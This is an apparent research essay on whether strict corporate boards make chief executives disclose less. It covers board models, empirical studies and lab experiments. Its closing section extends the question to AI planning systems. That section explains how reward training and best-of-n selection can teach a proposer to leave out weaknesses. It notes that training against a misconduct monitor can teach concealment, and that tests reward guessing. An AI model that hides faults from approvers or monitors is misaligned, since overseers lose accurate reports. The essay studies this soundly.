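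The third test by Dasgupta and colleagues, which uses directors' own share trades, is better because it depends on information that outsiders lack. Ravina and Sapienza had reported a gap in returns between executives and independent directors. Dasgupta and colleagues found that, on large purchases, this gap was smaller where politics were more similar. The difference was statistically significant in two of the four periods they measured, which ranged from 30 to 180 trading days. The results for sales were equally mixed. This is some of the most direct evidence that friendlier boards know more, though a director might also have learned something by noticing when the chief executive bought.

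It is hard to say how far this result applies to friendship in general. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant effect on crash risk from similarity in sex, age, race, industry experience or home county. They suggest that a chief executive with bad news has to trust the whole board, and that ordinary ties are too rare for that. By their account of Schmidt's published figures, only 4% of directors had a social tie to the chief executive and another 4% had worked with him, which together make less than one director on a board of nine. Their explanation is reasonable, and it also casts doubt on studies that call a board friendly because of a single tie. But they tested several kinds of similarity, and the result for politics may also be due to chance.

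Shareholders did not clearly gain either. Tobin's q was lower at firms with politically similar boards, except at those with strong shareholders, where it was neither lower nor higher.

A better test would combine the director deaths that Fracassi and Tate studied with firms' internal records. If several companies gave researchers access, they could measure the delay between a division first missing its budget and the miss first appearing in the board's papers. If friendship makes a chief executive more open, this delay should grow after a friend on the board dies. If friendship only softens the board's judgement, the delay should stay the same, but directors should react more harshly to the misses they read about.

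Directors can also have ties to executives below the chief executive. A Coca-Cola director who had once worked with the executive who dealt with foreign bottlers, for example, might have heard that the bottlers didn't want to carry Gatorade even if the chief executive never mentioned it. Udi Hoitash and Anahit Mkrtchyan studied such ties from 2001 to 2015 and summarize the results in *Directors’ Ties to Non-CEO Executives* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They counted a director as tied if he had worked elsewhere with one of the firm's executives other than the chief executive, or currently sat on another company's board with one. About 24% of firms had at least one such tie.

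The results are almost the reverse of those for ties to the chief executive. Boards with these ties were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Their firms made fewer acquisitions that lost shareholders a lot of money, and more that gained them a lot. Firms where a director had a tie to the chief financial officer were less likely to have to correct their accounts or be sued over them. If these ties caused the differences, directors can get information through friends and still be strict with the chief executive.

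But boards were less likely to appoint such directors when the chief executive was powerful. Hoitash and Mkrtchyan think powerful chief executives may be trying to keep other sources of information away from the board. The pattern also means that boards with these ties tended to have weaker chief executives, who would have been easier to dismiss anyway.

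## What do inside directors add?

A firm can put one of the chief executive's subordinates on the board instead of relying on directors who happen to know those subordinates. That subordinate would hear what the chief executive told the outside directors and would know what was missing.

An inside director might still keep quiet to protect his career unless he has a good reason to speak. In 1995 Joseph Graziano, Apple's chief financial officer and a director, objected strongly to the chief executive's business plan in front of the board. The other directors didn't support him, and he resigned the next day.

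### Rivals for the top job

Raheja (2005), in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition*, suggested that outside directors can supply the reason, because they help to choose the next chief executive. In her model, the chief executive proposes a project to a board made up of himself, some of his senior managers and some outsiders. The argument runs as follows:

1. The insiders know whether the project is good. The outsiders can find out only at a cost.
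2. The insiders share the chief executive's private benefits from a bad project, so they would happily vote for it.
3. They also want to succeed him. The outsiders can therefore reward a manager who warns them by voting for him when the job falls vacant.

Invented numbers show why rivalry matters. Suppose two managers on the board, A and B, both know that a proposed acquisition is a bad one. Each would gain $1 million from it in pay and status, and each values the top job at $10 million. If neither speaks, each has an even chance of the job. If only one of them warns the outsiders, they reject the deal and promote him. A can then expect:

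| | B keeps quiet | B speaks up |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | $6 million | $0 |
| **A speaks up** | $10 million | $5 million |

A and B each do better by speaking up, whatever the other does. So both speak, and each ends up with $5 million instead of the $6 million he would have expected if both had kept quiet. If A had no rival, he would expect to get the job anyway (unless the outsiders were willing to hire from another firm), so he would lose $1 million by giving a warning and gain nothing. Harris and Raviv, by contrast, treat the insiders as a single group with one bias, so adding an insider in their model would not make the others more candid.

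The outsiders must also be able to check a warning. Suppose they can confirm it with probability v, and otherwise believe the chief executive, who then gets rid of the manager who spoke. If B keeps quiet, speaking is worth $10 million × v to A, so he speaks only if v is above 60%. If the acquisition would bring him $4 million instead of $1 million, v has to be above 90%. This agrees with Raheja's general conclusion, quoted in Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005), that boards work best where outsiders can verify projects easily and insiders get few private benefits.

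The best mix of directors is a compromise. Insiders bring information, but outsiders can't outvote them if there are too many. Adding outsiders makes it easier to reject a bad project, but a larger group of them is harder to coordinate. Raheja recommended more insiders for fast-moving technology firms and more outsiders for mature industries. She advised against leaving the chief executive as the only insider, because managers can check one another and the board needs to know his possible successors.

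The bargain depends on a promise that outsiders may not want to keep. Once they have rejected the deal, they might prefer a more able candidate who told them nothing. A board also chooses a chief executive too rarely to earn much of a reputation for rewarding candour. But outsiders may want a manager who has put shareholders ahead of his boss, in which case they give up nothing by keeping the promise.

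Firms may not choose their boards the way the model recommends. *The determinants of corporate board size and composition* (Boone, Field and colleagues, 2007), which Raheja co-wrote, followed firms for ten years after they went public. Boards became larger and more independent as the firms grew. Board size seemed to reflect the costs and benefits of monitoring at each firm, but board independence did not.

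### Insiders with prospects elsewhere

If managers keep quiet because they depend on their boss, those with good prospects at other firms should be more useful directors. Masulis and Mobbs tested this in *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* by picking out inside directors who also sat on the board of an unrelated company. Other firms have noticed such a manager, so he can probably find another job. He also risks losing his outside seat if his own firm does badly.

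The sample covered 2,137 US firms from 1997 to 2006. It excluded firms whose chief executive was 64 or older, since these often add an insider only to groom a successor. Only about a tenth of the inside directors also had a seat on another firm's board. Replacing an ordinary inside director with one who had an outside seat was associated with an 8.8% higher Tobin's q. It was also associated with yearly operating cash flow higher by 1.3% of the firm's assets, or about $72 million for the average firm with inside directors. Ordinary inside directors made no clear difference, except at firms that spent heavily on research, where they were also associated with a higher q.

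Good managers attract invitations and help their own firms do well, so this comparison could reflect talent alone. Masulis and Mobbs therefore studied what happened when a manager took his first outside seat. They matched 91 such cases with firms of similar size in the same industry whose inside directors never got an outside seat. The two groups had performed about equally beforehand. Afterwards, operating cash flow rose by 0.8 percentage points at the firms whose managers took outside seats and fell by 1.6 points at the matched firms. This is stronger evidence, though companies may prefer to invite managers from firms that are about to do well.

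Investors also seem to value these directors. A firm's shares rose by 0.84% on average when one of its inside directors joined an unrelated board, although they had not clearly moved when the same managers joined their own firms' boards. Shares fell by 1.1% when insiders with outside seats left, but did not clearly move when other insiders left. The fall may partly reflect what a departure reveals about the firm, since talented executives sometimes leave because they are unhappy with the chief executive, as the Australian directors' institute notes in *dangers of lone insider boards*.

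None of this shows that the managers told outside directors more. The chief executive may simply have worked harder because a credible replacement sat on his board. The findings on company accounts are the most consistent with candour. Firms with these insiders were less likely to overstate their earnings, and less likely to misstate them deliberately. Outside directors have little chance of spotting such misstatements themselves, while a senior manager may know about them from his daily work.

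The evidence on acquisitions is harder to interpret. One more of these insiders on the board was associated with an announcement return about 1.6 percentage points higher on completed deals. A talented manager could achieve that by finding better targets. But boards with these insiders were also more likely to abandon a bid when investors disliked it, which requires directors willing to disappoint the chief executive rather than inside information.

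Chief executives may prefer less independent colleagues. The more of the firm a chief executive owned, the more insiders without outside board seats sat on its board, but the number with outside seats did not rise. This fits Hoitash and Mkrtchyan's findings on directors with ties to other executives. A less secure chief executive may have a reason to help his managers' careers. Masulis and Mobbs cite a 2009 model by Viral Acharya, Stewart Myers and Raghuram Rajan in which the chief executive supports his best people so that they will stay.

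These results could also explain why firms don't seem to follow Raheja's advice, since firms may want informed insiders only if those insiders are free to speak. Masulis and Mobbs found fewer ordinary insiders on the boards of research-heavy firms, where her model predicts more. Insiders with outside seats were more common there, although that link was not significant under another statistical method. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the share of firms with ordinary insiders on the board fell, while the share with these more independent insiders did not clearly change.

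### Boards with only one insider

Most large US firms have done what Raheja advised against and made the chief executive the only insider on the board. Chief Executive's *Some Boards can be too Independent, Research Says* reports that 73% of S&P 1500 boards had this structure, up from 41% in 2000. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) compared these boards with other S&P 1500 boards between 2003 and 2014. According to Chief Executive, firms with lone-insider boards were 27% more likely to engage in financial misconduct, and their net income was 10% lower on average.

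Romanek (2017) reports in *Excessive Pay* that their chief executives also earned about 81% more than their peers. A difference that large in total pay between similar firms is hard to believe. In Hwang and Kim's study, a socially independent board reduced pay by only about a quarter of the average. Zorn and colleagues were interested in pay above what a firm's size and performance would predict, so the 81% may refer to that excess.

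One explanation is that a chief executive who is the only insider can decide what the outsiders hear, with nobody to contradict him. Another is that a powerful chief executive both keeps potential rivals off the board and gets himself overpaid, in which case the lack of insiders is a symptom of his power. The study's findings about outside scrutiny give some support to the first explanation. According to Posner (2017), the harm to pay and performance was smaller at firms with more analysts or institutional shareholders, but the misconduct was not. Analysts can compare a firm's pay and profits with those of its competitors, but they are much less likely to notice a false entry in its accounts, which another executive might have mentioned to the board.

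Lone-insider boards may not be strict, even though they have only one insider. Faleye and colleagues found that intensive monitoring reduced chief executives' pay, but pay was higher at lone-insider firms. Many of the new outsiders may also have been the chief executive's friends. Wintoki and Xi, in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that firms without an independent majority responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms by replacing insiders with outsiders who had ties to the chief executive. By 2010 these firms had twice as many such directors as before the reforms, with no fall in profitability. The harm at lone-insider firms is therefore poor evidence that strict boards silence chief executives, and better evidence that outsiders need a second source of information.

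### Can outsiders get the truth by voting?

In a laboratory, researchers can observe exactly what insiders know. *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2003) reports the experiment on vetoes that Harris and Raviv describe. Each board had seven students, usually three insiders and four outsiders. In each round, someone drew a chip that made a project good or bad with equal probability, and showed it only to the insiders. In most sessions, the insiders could then talk to the outsiders before everyone voted in private.

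Insiders earned at least $0.90 if the board accepted a project, good or bad, and at most $0.60 if it didn't. Outsiders earned $0.70 from a good project, nothing from a bad one and $0.50 from a rejection. If the insiders recommended every project, an outsider would earn more by rejecting them all ($0.50 a round) than by accepting them all ($0.35 on average). If the insiders were honest, he could earn an average of $0.60 by following their advice. The insiders would also earn more by being honest than by having every project rejected.

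| Board | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Seven insiders, no outsiders | 17 of 30 |
| Three insiders and four outsiders, regrouped every round | 50 of 50 |
| The same mix, with each group kept together | 43 of 50 |
| The same mix, kept together but not allowed to talk | 19 of 30 |

Boards without outsiders accepted every bad project, because nobody on them had a reason to block one.

Real boards stay together for years, so the most relevant groups are those whose members also stayed together. In four of their five sessions, the insiders tried to pass off the first bad project as a good one. The boards approved only two bad projects in all, but they also rejected five good ones, often soon after the outsiders discovered that the insiders had misled them. Most of the harm from dishonesty therefore came from lost trust.

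Some sessions included a penalty for dissent. If the insiders disagreed among themselves, there was a 20% chance that each of them would lose $0.35. The penalty made little difference, although in theory it should help keep insiders honest, because an insider who voted against the others to support a bad project would risk losing money without changing the result.

The penalty fell on all the insiders equally, and none of them was another's boss. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main objection to relying on inside directors, which is that they may not speak up against the person who controls their careers. Graziano faced a chief executive who could make his position untenable, while the students only had to agree with two equals who had the same interests. The results are good evidence only that a veto can make insiders honest as a group.

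A later experiment by Gillette, Noe and Rebello suggests that boards may not need several insiders. Among the designs they compared, single boards controlled by outsiders made the right decision most often, whether they had one insider or more. However, the students in the 2003 experiment learned the result after every round, so a liar could not go undetected for long. If a lone chief executive had misled Coca-Cola's directors about Gatorade's prospects abroad, they might have needed years to find out.

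## Does separating advice from monitoring restore candour?

A chief executive who consults his board confides in people who can overrule him. A firm could avoid this by having one group advise him and another hold the power to overrule him. In theory, he would then tell his advisers everything, however strict his monitors were. Some evidence suggests that firms choose separate boards for roughly the reasons proposed in the theory, but nobody has shown that executives confide more in advisers who have no power over them.

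### The model with two boards

Adams and Ferreira analysed this arrangement by splitting the single board in their model into two. One advises the chief executive but can't overrule him, while the other can take control of the decision but gives no advice. The two boards don't share what they hear.

The chief executive tells his advisers θ, the fact that shows which projects are worth investigating, because he gets better advice and risks nothing. He tells the monitors nothing, unless he values control so little that he would welcome well-informed monitors taking over the decision. Shareholders should therefore make the monitoring body fully independent, because he would withhold the information even from lenient monitors, whereas a single board could lose it by being strict.

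The monitors still learn θ for themselves with probability 1 − c. When they do, they take control with probability σ²ε + g², as a fully independent single board would. When they don't, they leave the decision to him. In the running example, where his bias g is 1/12, shareholders would lose 0.083 on average if the monitors guessed, but only 0.035 if a well-advised chief executive decided. The expected level of monitoring is therefore

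(1 − c)(σ²ε + g²).

The factor 1 − c represents the loss from separation. A single board can use what the chief executive tells it both to advise and to monitor him, but separate monitors never receive that information.

### Two bodies or one friendly board?

A friendly single board, with the highest independence at which the executive will still talk, monitors with intensity I′(σ²ε + g²). The advice is equally good under either arrangement, so shareholders should prefer whichever monitors more. Separate advising and monitoring bodies provide more monitoring than the single board if 1 − c is greater than I′.

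When the chief executive's benefit from control, b, is 4, I′ is about 0.50, so two bodies are better if c is below that. At c = 0.3, expected monitoring is about 0.024 with two bodies and 0.017 with one friendly board. At c = 0.8, two bodies would monitor with an intensity of only 0.007, so the friendly board is better.

The choice also depends on b. Up to about 2.03, a strict single board is best, because he tells it everything and it can use what it hears for both jobs. Above that, a friendly single board is best until b reaches a level that depends on c:

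| Chance that only the chief executive is informed, c | Two bodies become better than a friendly board when b exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 4.03 |
| 0.8 | 10.03 |

If firms can separate advising from monitoring, the case for a friendly board is much narrower. It applies mainly to firms whose directors can rarely learn the facts for themselves.

In the example, shareholders lose little by choosing the wrong one of these two arrangements. At b = 4 and c = 0.3, they lose 0.0339 with two bodies and 0.0341 with a friendly board, compared with about 0.051 with a strict single board that the executive tells nothing. Both arrangements get him to talk, and nearly all the benefit comes from that. The gap between them grows when monitoring succeeds more often. If monitoring cost a tenth as much (b = 0.4), the losses would be 0.0263 with two bodies and 0.0282 with a friendly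 board, a difference of about 7%.

Separation also lets shareholders choose advisers who share the chief executive's bias and monitors who think like shareholders. The advisers then have no reason to distort their advice. They can tell him exactly what they have found, and the average loss when he decides falls from 0.035 to 0.007. On a single board, directors who shared his bias would never want to overrule him.

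### What if the advisers talk to the monitors?

If the two bodies shared everything, Adams and Ferreira point out, they would work like a single board. They don't analyse a partial leak, but we can extend the example to include one. Suppose that the advisers pass θ on with probability λ, and that the monitors can then use it as well as if they had found it themselves. The chief executive will still confide fully in his advisers if

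σ²M − σ²ε ≥ λ(σ²ε + g²)(b + g² − σ²ε).

The left side is the value of the advice to him, and the right side is what he expects to lose through the leak. At b = 4, the condition holds as long as λ is below about 40%. Above that he starts to hold back, and above about 50% he tells the advisers nothing. If he valued control twice as much, he would start to hold back at about 20%.

Below the limit, a leak helps shareholders, because the monitors learn more and the executive keeps talking. Even at c = 0.8, two bodies with a 40% leak would monitor slightly more than the friendly board does. So a firm shouldn't necessarily try to stop all leaks between the two bodies. But it couldn't easily tell where the limit was, and if the leak exceeded it, the firm would lose the advice as well.

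The law often requires executives to share some information with the board. German management boards, for example, have a legal duty to report regularly to their supervisory boards, yet in a 1997 account quoted by Adams and Ferreira, Thomas Clarke and Richard Bostock describe the flow of information between the two as "sparse" in many companies. Clarke and Bostock saw this as a defect, while Adams and Ferreira argue that it may sometimes serve shareholders. The account suggests that a duty to report doesn't guarantee that supervisors learn much. They can enforce the duty only if they notice that something is missing.

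Two-tier boards also differ from the model in that they separate running the firm from supervising it, which doesn't necessarily give the chief executive a safe source of outside advice. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), the executive board of a two-tier French company runs the firm, the supervisory board appoints the executive board's members, and nobody may sit on both. The chief executive's closest advisers are therefore other executives, who owe their jobs to the supervisors. An executive hoping for promotion might tell the supervisors about a bad project, as the managers in Raheja's model do. Directors with experience elsewhere, such as people who had bought food companies before, would normally sit on the supervisory board, where the chief executive has most reason to be guarded.

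### Which firms choose two boards?

Since 1966, France has let companies choose between one board and two. The model predicts that two boards will suit firms whose chief executives value control highly, and that one board will suit firms whose directors depend heavily on the chief executive for information.

Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, found that firms where insiders knew much more than outsiders tended to have a single board, while firms whose managers had more opportunity to extract private benefits tended to have two. Chief executives' jobs also depended more on performance at firms with two boards, which suggests closer monitoring. The researchers considered their results broadly consistent with Adams and Ferreira's model.

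A simpler theory would also explain these choices. If managers have opportunities to enrich themselves, shareholders will want a strong monitor whatever the managers disclose. And if outsiders can't understand a firm, a separate board of outsiders may not be worth having. An earlier paper from the same project, *Lessons from The French Exception*, found that firms were less likely to have two boards if financial markets and institutions already monitored them well. This suggests that firms adopt a second board mainly for more monitoring, but it offers little evidence on whether they also hope to make the chief executive franker with his advisers.

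It isn't clear that French two-tier boards monitor more. Nguyen (2011), in *Ownership Structure and Board Characteristics as Determinants of CEO Turnover*, studied the largest listed French firms from 1994 to 2001 and found that those with two boards were less likely to dismiss their chief executives for poor performance. This conflicts with Belot and colleagues' result. Dismissals are also a poor guide to disclosure, since supervisors can see a bad year in the accounts without the chief executive telling them.

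More than half of the European Union's member states now let public companies choose their board structure. Gelter and Siems (2026), in *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe*, examined 147,000 firms in 14 European countries and found that the choice was associated with a firm's owners, directors and type. They describe several possible motives unrelated to candour, such as limiting interference by a large shareholder or putting employee representatives on a supervisory board where they will have less influence. In earlier work, they found that a country's history was the main reason one structure was more popular there than the other.

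Findings on how the two structures perform are also mixed. Gelter and Siems's 2024 comparison found few significant differences in measures such as revenue and debt. Of the other studies they review, one found a higher Tobin's q at firms with single boards, while another found that single boards were more likely to side with the chief executive and raise his pay. The higher pay fits the idea that separate supervisors are stricter. Supporters of single boards argue that information flows faster when executives and outside directors work together, but none of these studies measured that flow.

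### Separate monitors in the laboratory

In *Board Structures Around the World*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2008) compared single-tier and two-tier boards in a version of their earlier voting experiment, in which only the insiders knew whether a project was good.

On the two-tier boards, four insiders met and voted first. If most of them supported a project, one of them reported the vote to three outsiders, who could question him before voting. The project went ahead unless at least two outsiders voted against it. On the single boards, everyone discussed the project and then voted at the same time.

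In the sessions that regrouped the participants after every round, the boards performed as follows:

| Board | Correct decisions | Bad projects that every insider voted against |
|---|---|---|
| Single, three insiders and four outsiders | at least 93% | 28 of 33 |
| Two-tier, four insiders and three outsiders | 80% | 19 of 34 |
| Single, four insiders and three outsiders | 62% | 3 of 28 |

Giving the outsiders a separate veto helped when they were in a minority, but giving them a majority on a single board worked better. In theory, the two-tier boards could have matched single boards with an outsider majority, but their insiders recommended more bad projects and the boards rejected more good ones. Two-tier boards still did worse when participants stayed in the same groups throughout, again because the boards rejected good projects. Gillette and colleagues concluded that two-tier boards are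 least suited to fast-growing firms with many investment opportunities.

These results illustrate the cost of separation in the model. Monitors who met the insiders' representative only after the insiders had voted seem to have been harder to inform, and perhaps easier to deceive. However, the two-tier boards also had one more insider than the most successful single boards, so separation may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also leaves out the benefit of separation, because the outsiders had no expertise and nobody advised the insiders. A better test would give some participants useful knowledge and compare how much the insiders tell them when they have a veto and when they don't.

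### Separating the jobs within a single board

A firm with one board can still divide the work among its directors. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee resembles a supervisory board, which would support making it fully independent. They warn against appointing members whom executives consult on other matters. They cite a study by Mark DeFond and colleagues in which investors welcomed new audit committee members who were accounting experts, but not those with other financial expertise. The result fits their advice, but investors may have thought that accountants would be better at checking accounts.

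US boards have moved much of their work to committees. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2015), an early draft covering 1996 to 2010, measures work as the number of meetings multiplied by the number of directors on each committee or board. By this measure, committees did 36% of all board work before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 47% afterwards. At S&P 1500 firms, the share of committee work done without any insiders rose from 21% to 41%.

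Busier boards were associated with lower firm value, mainly at firms where committees did much of the work and independent directors had less contact with insiders. Poor performance can also make a board meet more often, so Adams and colleagues predicted each board's activity from how busy its directors had been at other firms. They didn't make a similar correction for how much work a board gave its committees, so the evidence about committees is weaker.

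If the result is right, committees may have the main drawback of separation without its main benefit. They keep monitors away from the insiders who could inform them, but the same independent directors also sit on the full board. Because a director who reviews the chief executive's pay can also vote against his acquisitions, the chief executive has no more reason to confide in that director than before.

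Putting different people in the two roles comes closer to the model. The nearest example is an independent director who sits on none of the monitoring committees. Faleye and colleagues linked the presence of such directors to a higher Tobin's q. But this director still votes on large proposals and attends every board meeting with the monitors. In the example above, the chief executive would confide in him fully only if she thought there was at least a 60% chance that the monitors wouldn't hear about it. Few directors could promise that. If an adviser learned that foreign bottlers would refuse to carry Gatorade, he could hardly let his colleagues approve the Quaker bid without telling them.

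This makes it difficult to credit the higher q to greater candour rather than to the adviser's spare time or his own experience.

### Advisers outside the firm

People with no role in the firm have no vote on its board and no fellow directors to inform. For the *2025 Director Coaching and Kitchen Cabinet Survey* (2025), Stanford's business school, the Hoover Institution (a research centre at Stanford) and a consulting firm asked 79 company directors in spring 2025 whom they turned to for advice. Of these directors, 86% relied on informal advisers and 18% had used a paid coach. In a companion survey of chief executives, 58% had used a coach.

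The directors' most common informal advisers were board members of unaffiliated companies, whom 72% consulted, and former colleagues, whom 60% consulted. These people understand boards but can't vote on the director's proposals or dismiss him. Amit Seru, who co-wrote the survey, said such advisers were especially useful on sensitive matters that required trust and discretion.

We would expect this if people prefer to take advice from those who have no power over them. But directors might also consult outsiders because the outsiders know different things, or because they are old friends who are easy to reach. The survey didn't cover what directors told these advisers but kept from their own boards. It is also small, and most of its detail concerns directors, who have less to fear from a board than its chief executive does.

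A chief executive with good outside advisers may tell his board even less. In Adams and Ferreira's single-board model, if he could get equally good advice elsewhere, he would gain nothing by confiding in the board and would still face the extra monitoring, so a friendlier board would no longer persuade him to speak. Shareholders might as well make the board strict, leaving the firm with much the same arrangement as the two-board model.

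Outside advisers can rarely replace directors completely, though. An executive planning a secret $14 billion bid can't safely discuss it with a friend at another company, who might let it slip to a rival bidder or someone who would trade on the news. Consultants and bankers can sign confidentiality agreements, but they may favour the deal because it will earn them fees. The people who are easiest to confide in may therefore be the least useful for the large, unusual decisions in the model.

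### Will he listen to advisers who can't stop him?

In the model, the chief executive always uses the advice he gets, because it helps him find the project he prefers. But even with perfect advice, his preferred project still differs from the shareholders' by g. Suppose an adviser had told Douglas Daft that foreign bottlers didn't want Gatorade. Daft could have lowered the bid if he wanted a profitable deal, or carried on with it unchanged if he mainly wanted a bigger company. Warren Buffett's reservations were harder to ignore because he had a vote.

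In the Hoover Institution's survey, 92% of directors said they were extremely or very satisfied with their informal advisers. This doesn't show that they follow unwelcome advice, because people choose their informal advisers and can stop consulting the ones who disagree with them.

The monitors therefore still matter, and if the chief executive needs their approval, they may learn more than the two-board model predicts. But he could choose which evidence to show them. Coca-Cola's managers, for example, might have presented Gatorade's sales and left out the bottlers' objections.

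Before approving anything, the monitors could insist on seeing what the advisers had told the executive. This would make it harder for him to hide a warning he had already received. But he would know about the rule when he spoke to his advisers, so he would have the same reason to be careful with them as with the monitors.

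## Does strict evaluation train AI systems to disclose less?

People who use AI systems to make plans also have to decide who approves the plans. In notes written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Eric Drexler describes an *open agency model* for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. People set the goal, some AI systems generate many different plans, others criticize and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan step by step within a budget. One capable system could fill several of these roles. Drexler prefers this to a single AI that both plans and acts, partly because the planners have to put their plans in a form others can read.

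The *proposer* is the system that puts forward a plan, and the *approver* is the system or person that accepts or rejects it. If a strict board hears less from its chief executive, a strict approver might hear less from its proposer. Evaluation does seem to affect what AI systems disclose, but an evaluator's overall strictness seems to matter less than whether it treats an admitted fault worse than a hidden one. Most of the evidence comes from quiz questions rather than plans.

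### How like an executive is an AI proposer?

Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system produces many outputs and an evaluator gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then adjusts the system to produce more outputs like those that scored well. The evaluator can be a person, a program that checks answers, or a *reward model*, which is a second AI system trained to predict people's ratings.

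Adams and Ferreira's 2007 argument holds only if the chief executive knows things the board doesn't, has different goals from the shareholders, loses something by disclosing information, and gains from the board's advice.

AI systems seem to have private information, at least about how reliable their own answers are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring false answers, cites evidence that larger language models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice questions. An approver who reads only the finished plan doesn't see that estimate. But an approver can ask an AI system the same question in a separate conversation or examine its internal workings, which no board could do with a chief executive.

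The proposer and the approver can have different aims even if the proposer has no ambitions of its own. Drexler argues that a planning model can take its goal from the instructions it receives. But if its reward is approval, training will favour plans that get approved, which aren't always good plans if the approver makes mistakes. If mentioning a weakness makes approval less likely, training will also discourage disclosure.

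In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive may accept a greater risk of losing control in return for a better project, so a friendlier board could lead the chief executive to disclose more. This doesn't carry over to a proposer whose reward depends only on approval. Such a proposer gains nothing from a better project, so it can only lose by disclosing a weakness to an approver that might overrule it. Making the approver more lenient wouldn't change that unless the approver accepted every proposal.

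The proposer would gain from advice if the approver returned plans with comments and considered the revised versions. Even then, disclosing a weakness would benefit the proposer only if the comments could help fix it. The proposer would still lose by disclosing weaknesses that nobody could fix, and the approver most needs to hear about those.

### Silence without a motive

A chief executive keeps quiet because he foresees what the board will do. An AI proposer can become silent without foreseeing anything.

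Suppose a firm trains a system to draft acquisition plans. At first, half of its drafts of a bid for Quaker mention that foreign bottlers may refuse to carry Gatorade, and half leave this out. The approver accepts 60% of the drafts that mention the problem and 80% of those that don't. A standard mathematical description of the training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the output's expected reward, in this case its chance of being accepted, and β measures how much weight the training gives to reward relative to keeping the system as it was. Even if the system doesn't fear rejection or intend to deceive anyone, the share of drafts that leave out the problem rises from 50% to 73% at β = 5, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

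Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this description to prove when training makes an unwanted behaviour more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Weak training does this if outputs with the behaviour score higher on average than outputs without it. Strong training can also do it when those outputs score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely well. The result also depends on how common the behaviour was before training. If only 1% of the Quaker drafts had left out the bottlers to begin with, β = 10 would raise that share to about 7%.

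Shapira and colleagues found a similar effect when nobody trains the system and the evaluator only picks the best of several outputs. Suppose half the drafts mention the bottlers, and the approver scores every draft that mentions them below every draft that doesn't. If the approver chooses the best of four drafts, the winner will mention the bottlers only if all four do, so it will leave them out 94% of the time. This is a concern for Drexler's model, in which planners produce many plans and critics help to choose between them. Having more plans should help the critics find a good one, but it also makes it more likely that at least one plan omits its worst feature. Drexler notes that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, but a plan can be well explained and still omit the bottlers.

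Training a system against a monitor that penalizes misconduct can likewise teach it to conceal the misconduct instead of giving it up.

### Scoring rules and admitted ignorance

The clearest example of evaluation discouraging disclosure is testing that makes language models less likely to say "I don't know". Models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. When researchers asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward them for it.

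Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. The model therefore does better by guessing, even when it has only a 1 in 365 chance of getting a birthday right.

Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. The expected score from answering is then

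p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would expect to gain 0.2 points by answering at the 50% threshold, and to lose 0.6 points at the 75% threshold.

The version with penalties is stricter, but it gives a model more reason to be candid. An ordinary test discourages candour because it scores an admission of ignorance the same as a mistake. Strictness can therefore improve a report, as it did when the chief executive designed the test, provided that the test penalises errors and not admissions of ignorance.

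Most tests favor guessing over admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers from 1 to 10. They are told to give a 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors.

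One of the nine, SWE-bench, comes close to evaluating proposals. It gives a model a software problem and accepts the proposed repair if it passes a set of tests. Reporting uncertainty about how to fix the problem gets the same score as submitting a broken repair. The other benchmarks mostly consist of questions or exercises, so they only resemble the approval of plans.

### Do models respond to the scoring?

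OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, left 52% of the questions unanswered, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini left only 1% unanswered, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

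*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in Nature, reports a similar comparison with and without telling the models how they would be scored. When the models were told, the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
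|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It answered about another 62% of the questions, but got only about another 6% right. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible. This is good evidence that the model had useful information about its own reliability, and that a change in the stated scoring could stop it from disclosing that information. But the model was explicitly instructed to guess, so the result may show only that it follows instructions. It doesn't show what a model would learn to do if nobody mentioned the scoring.

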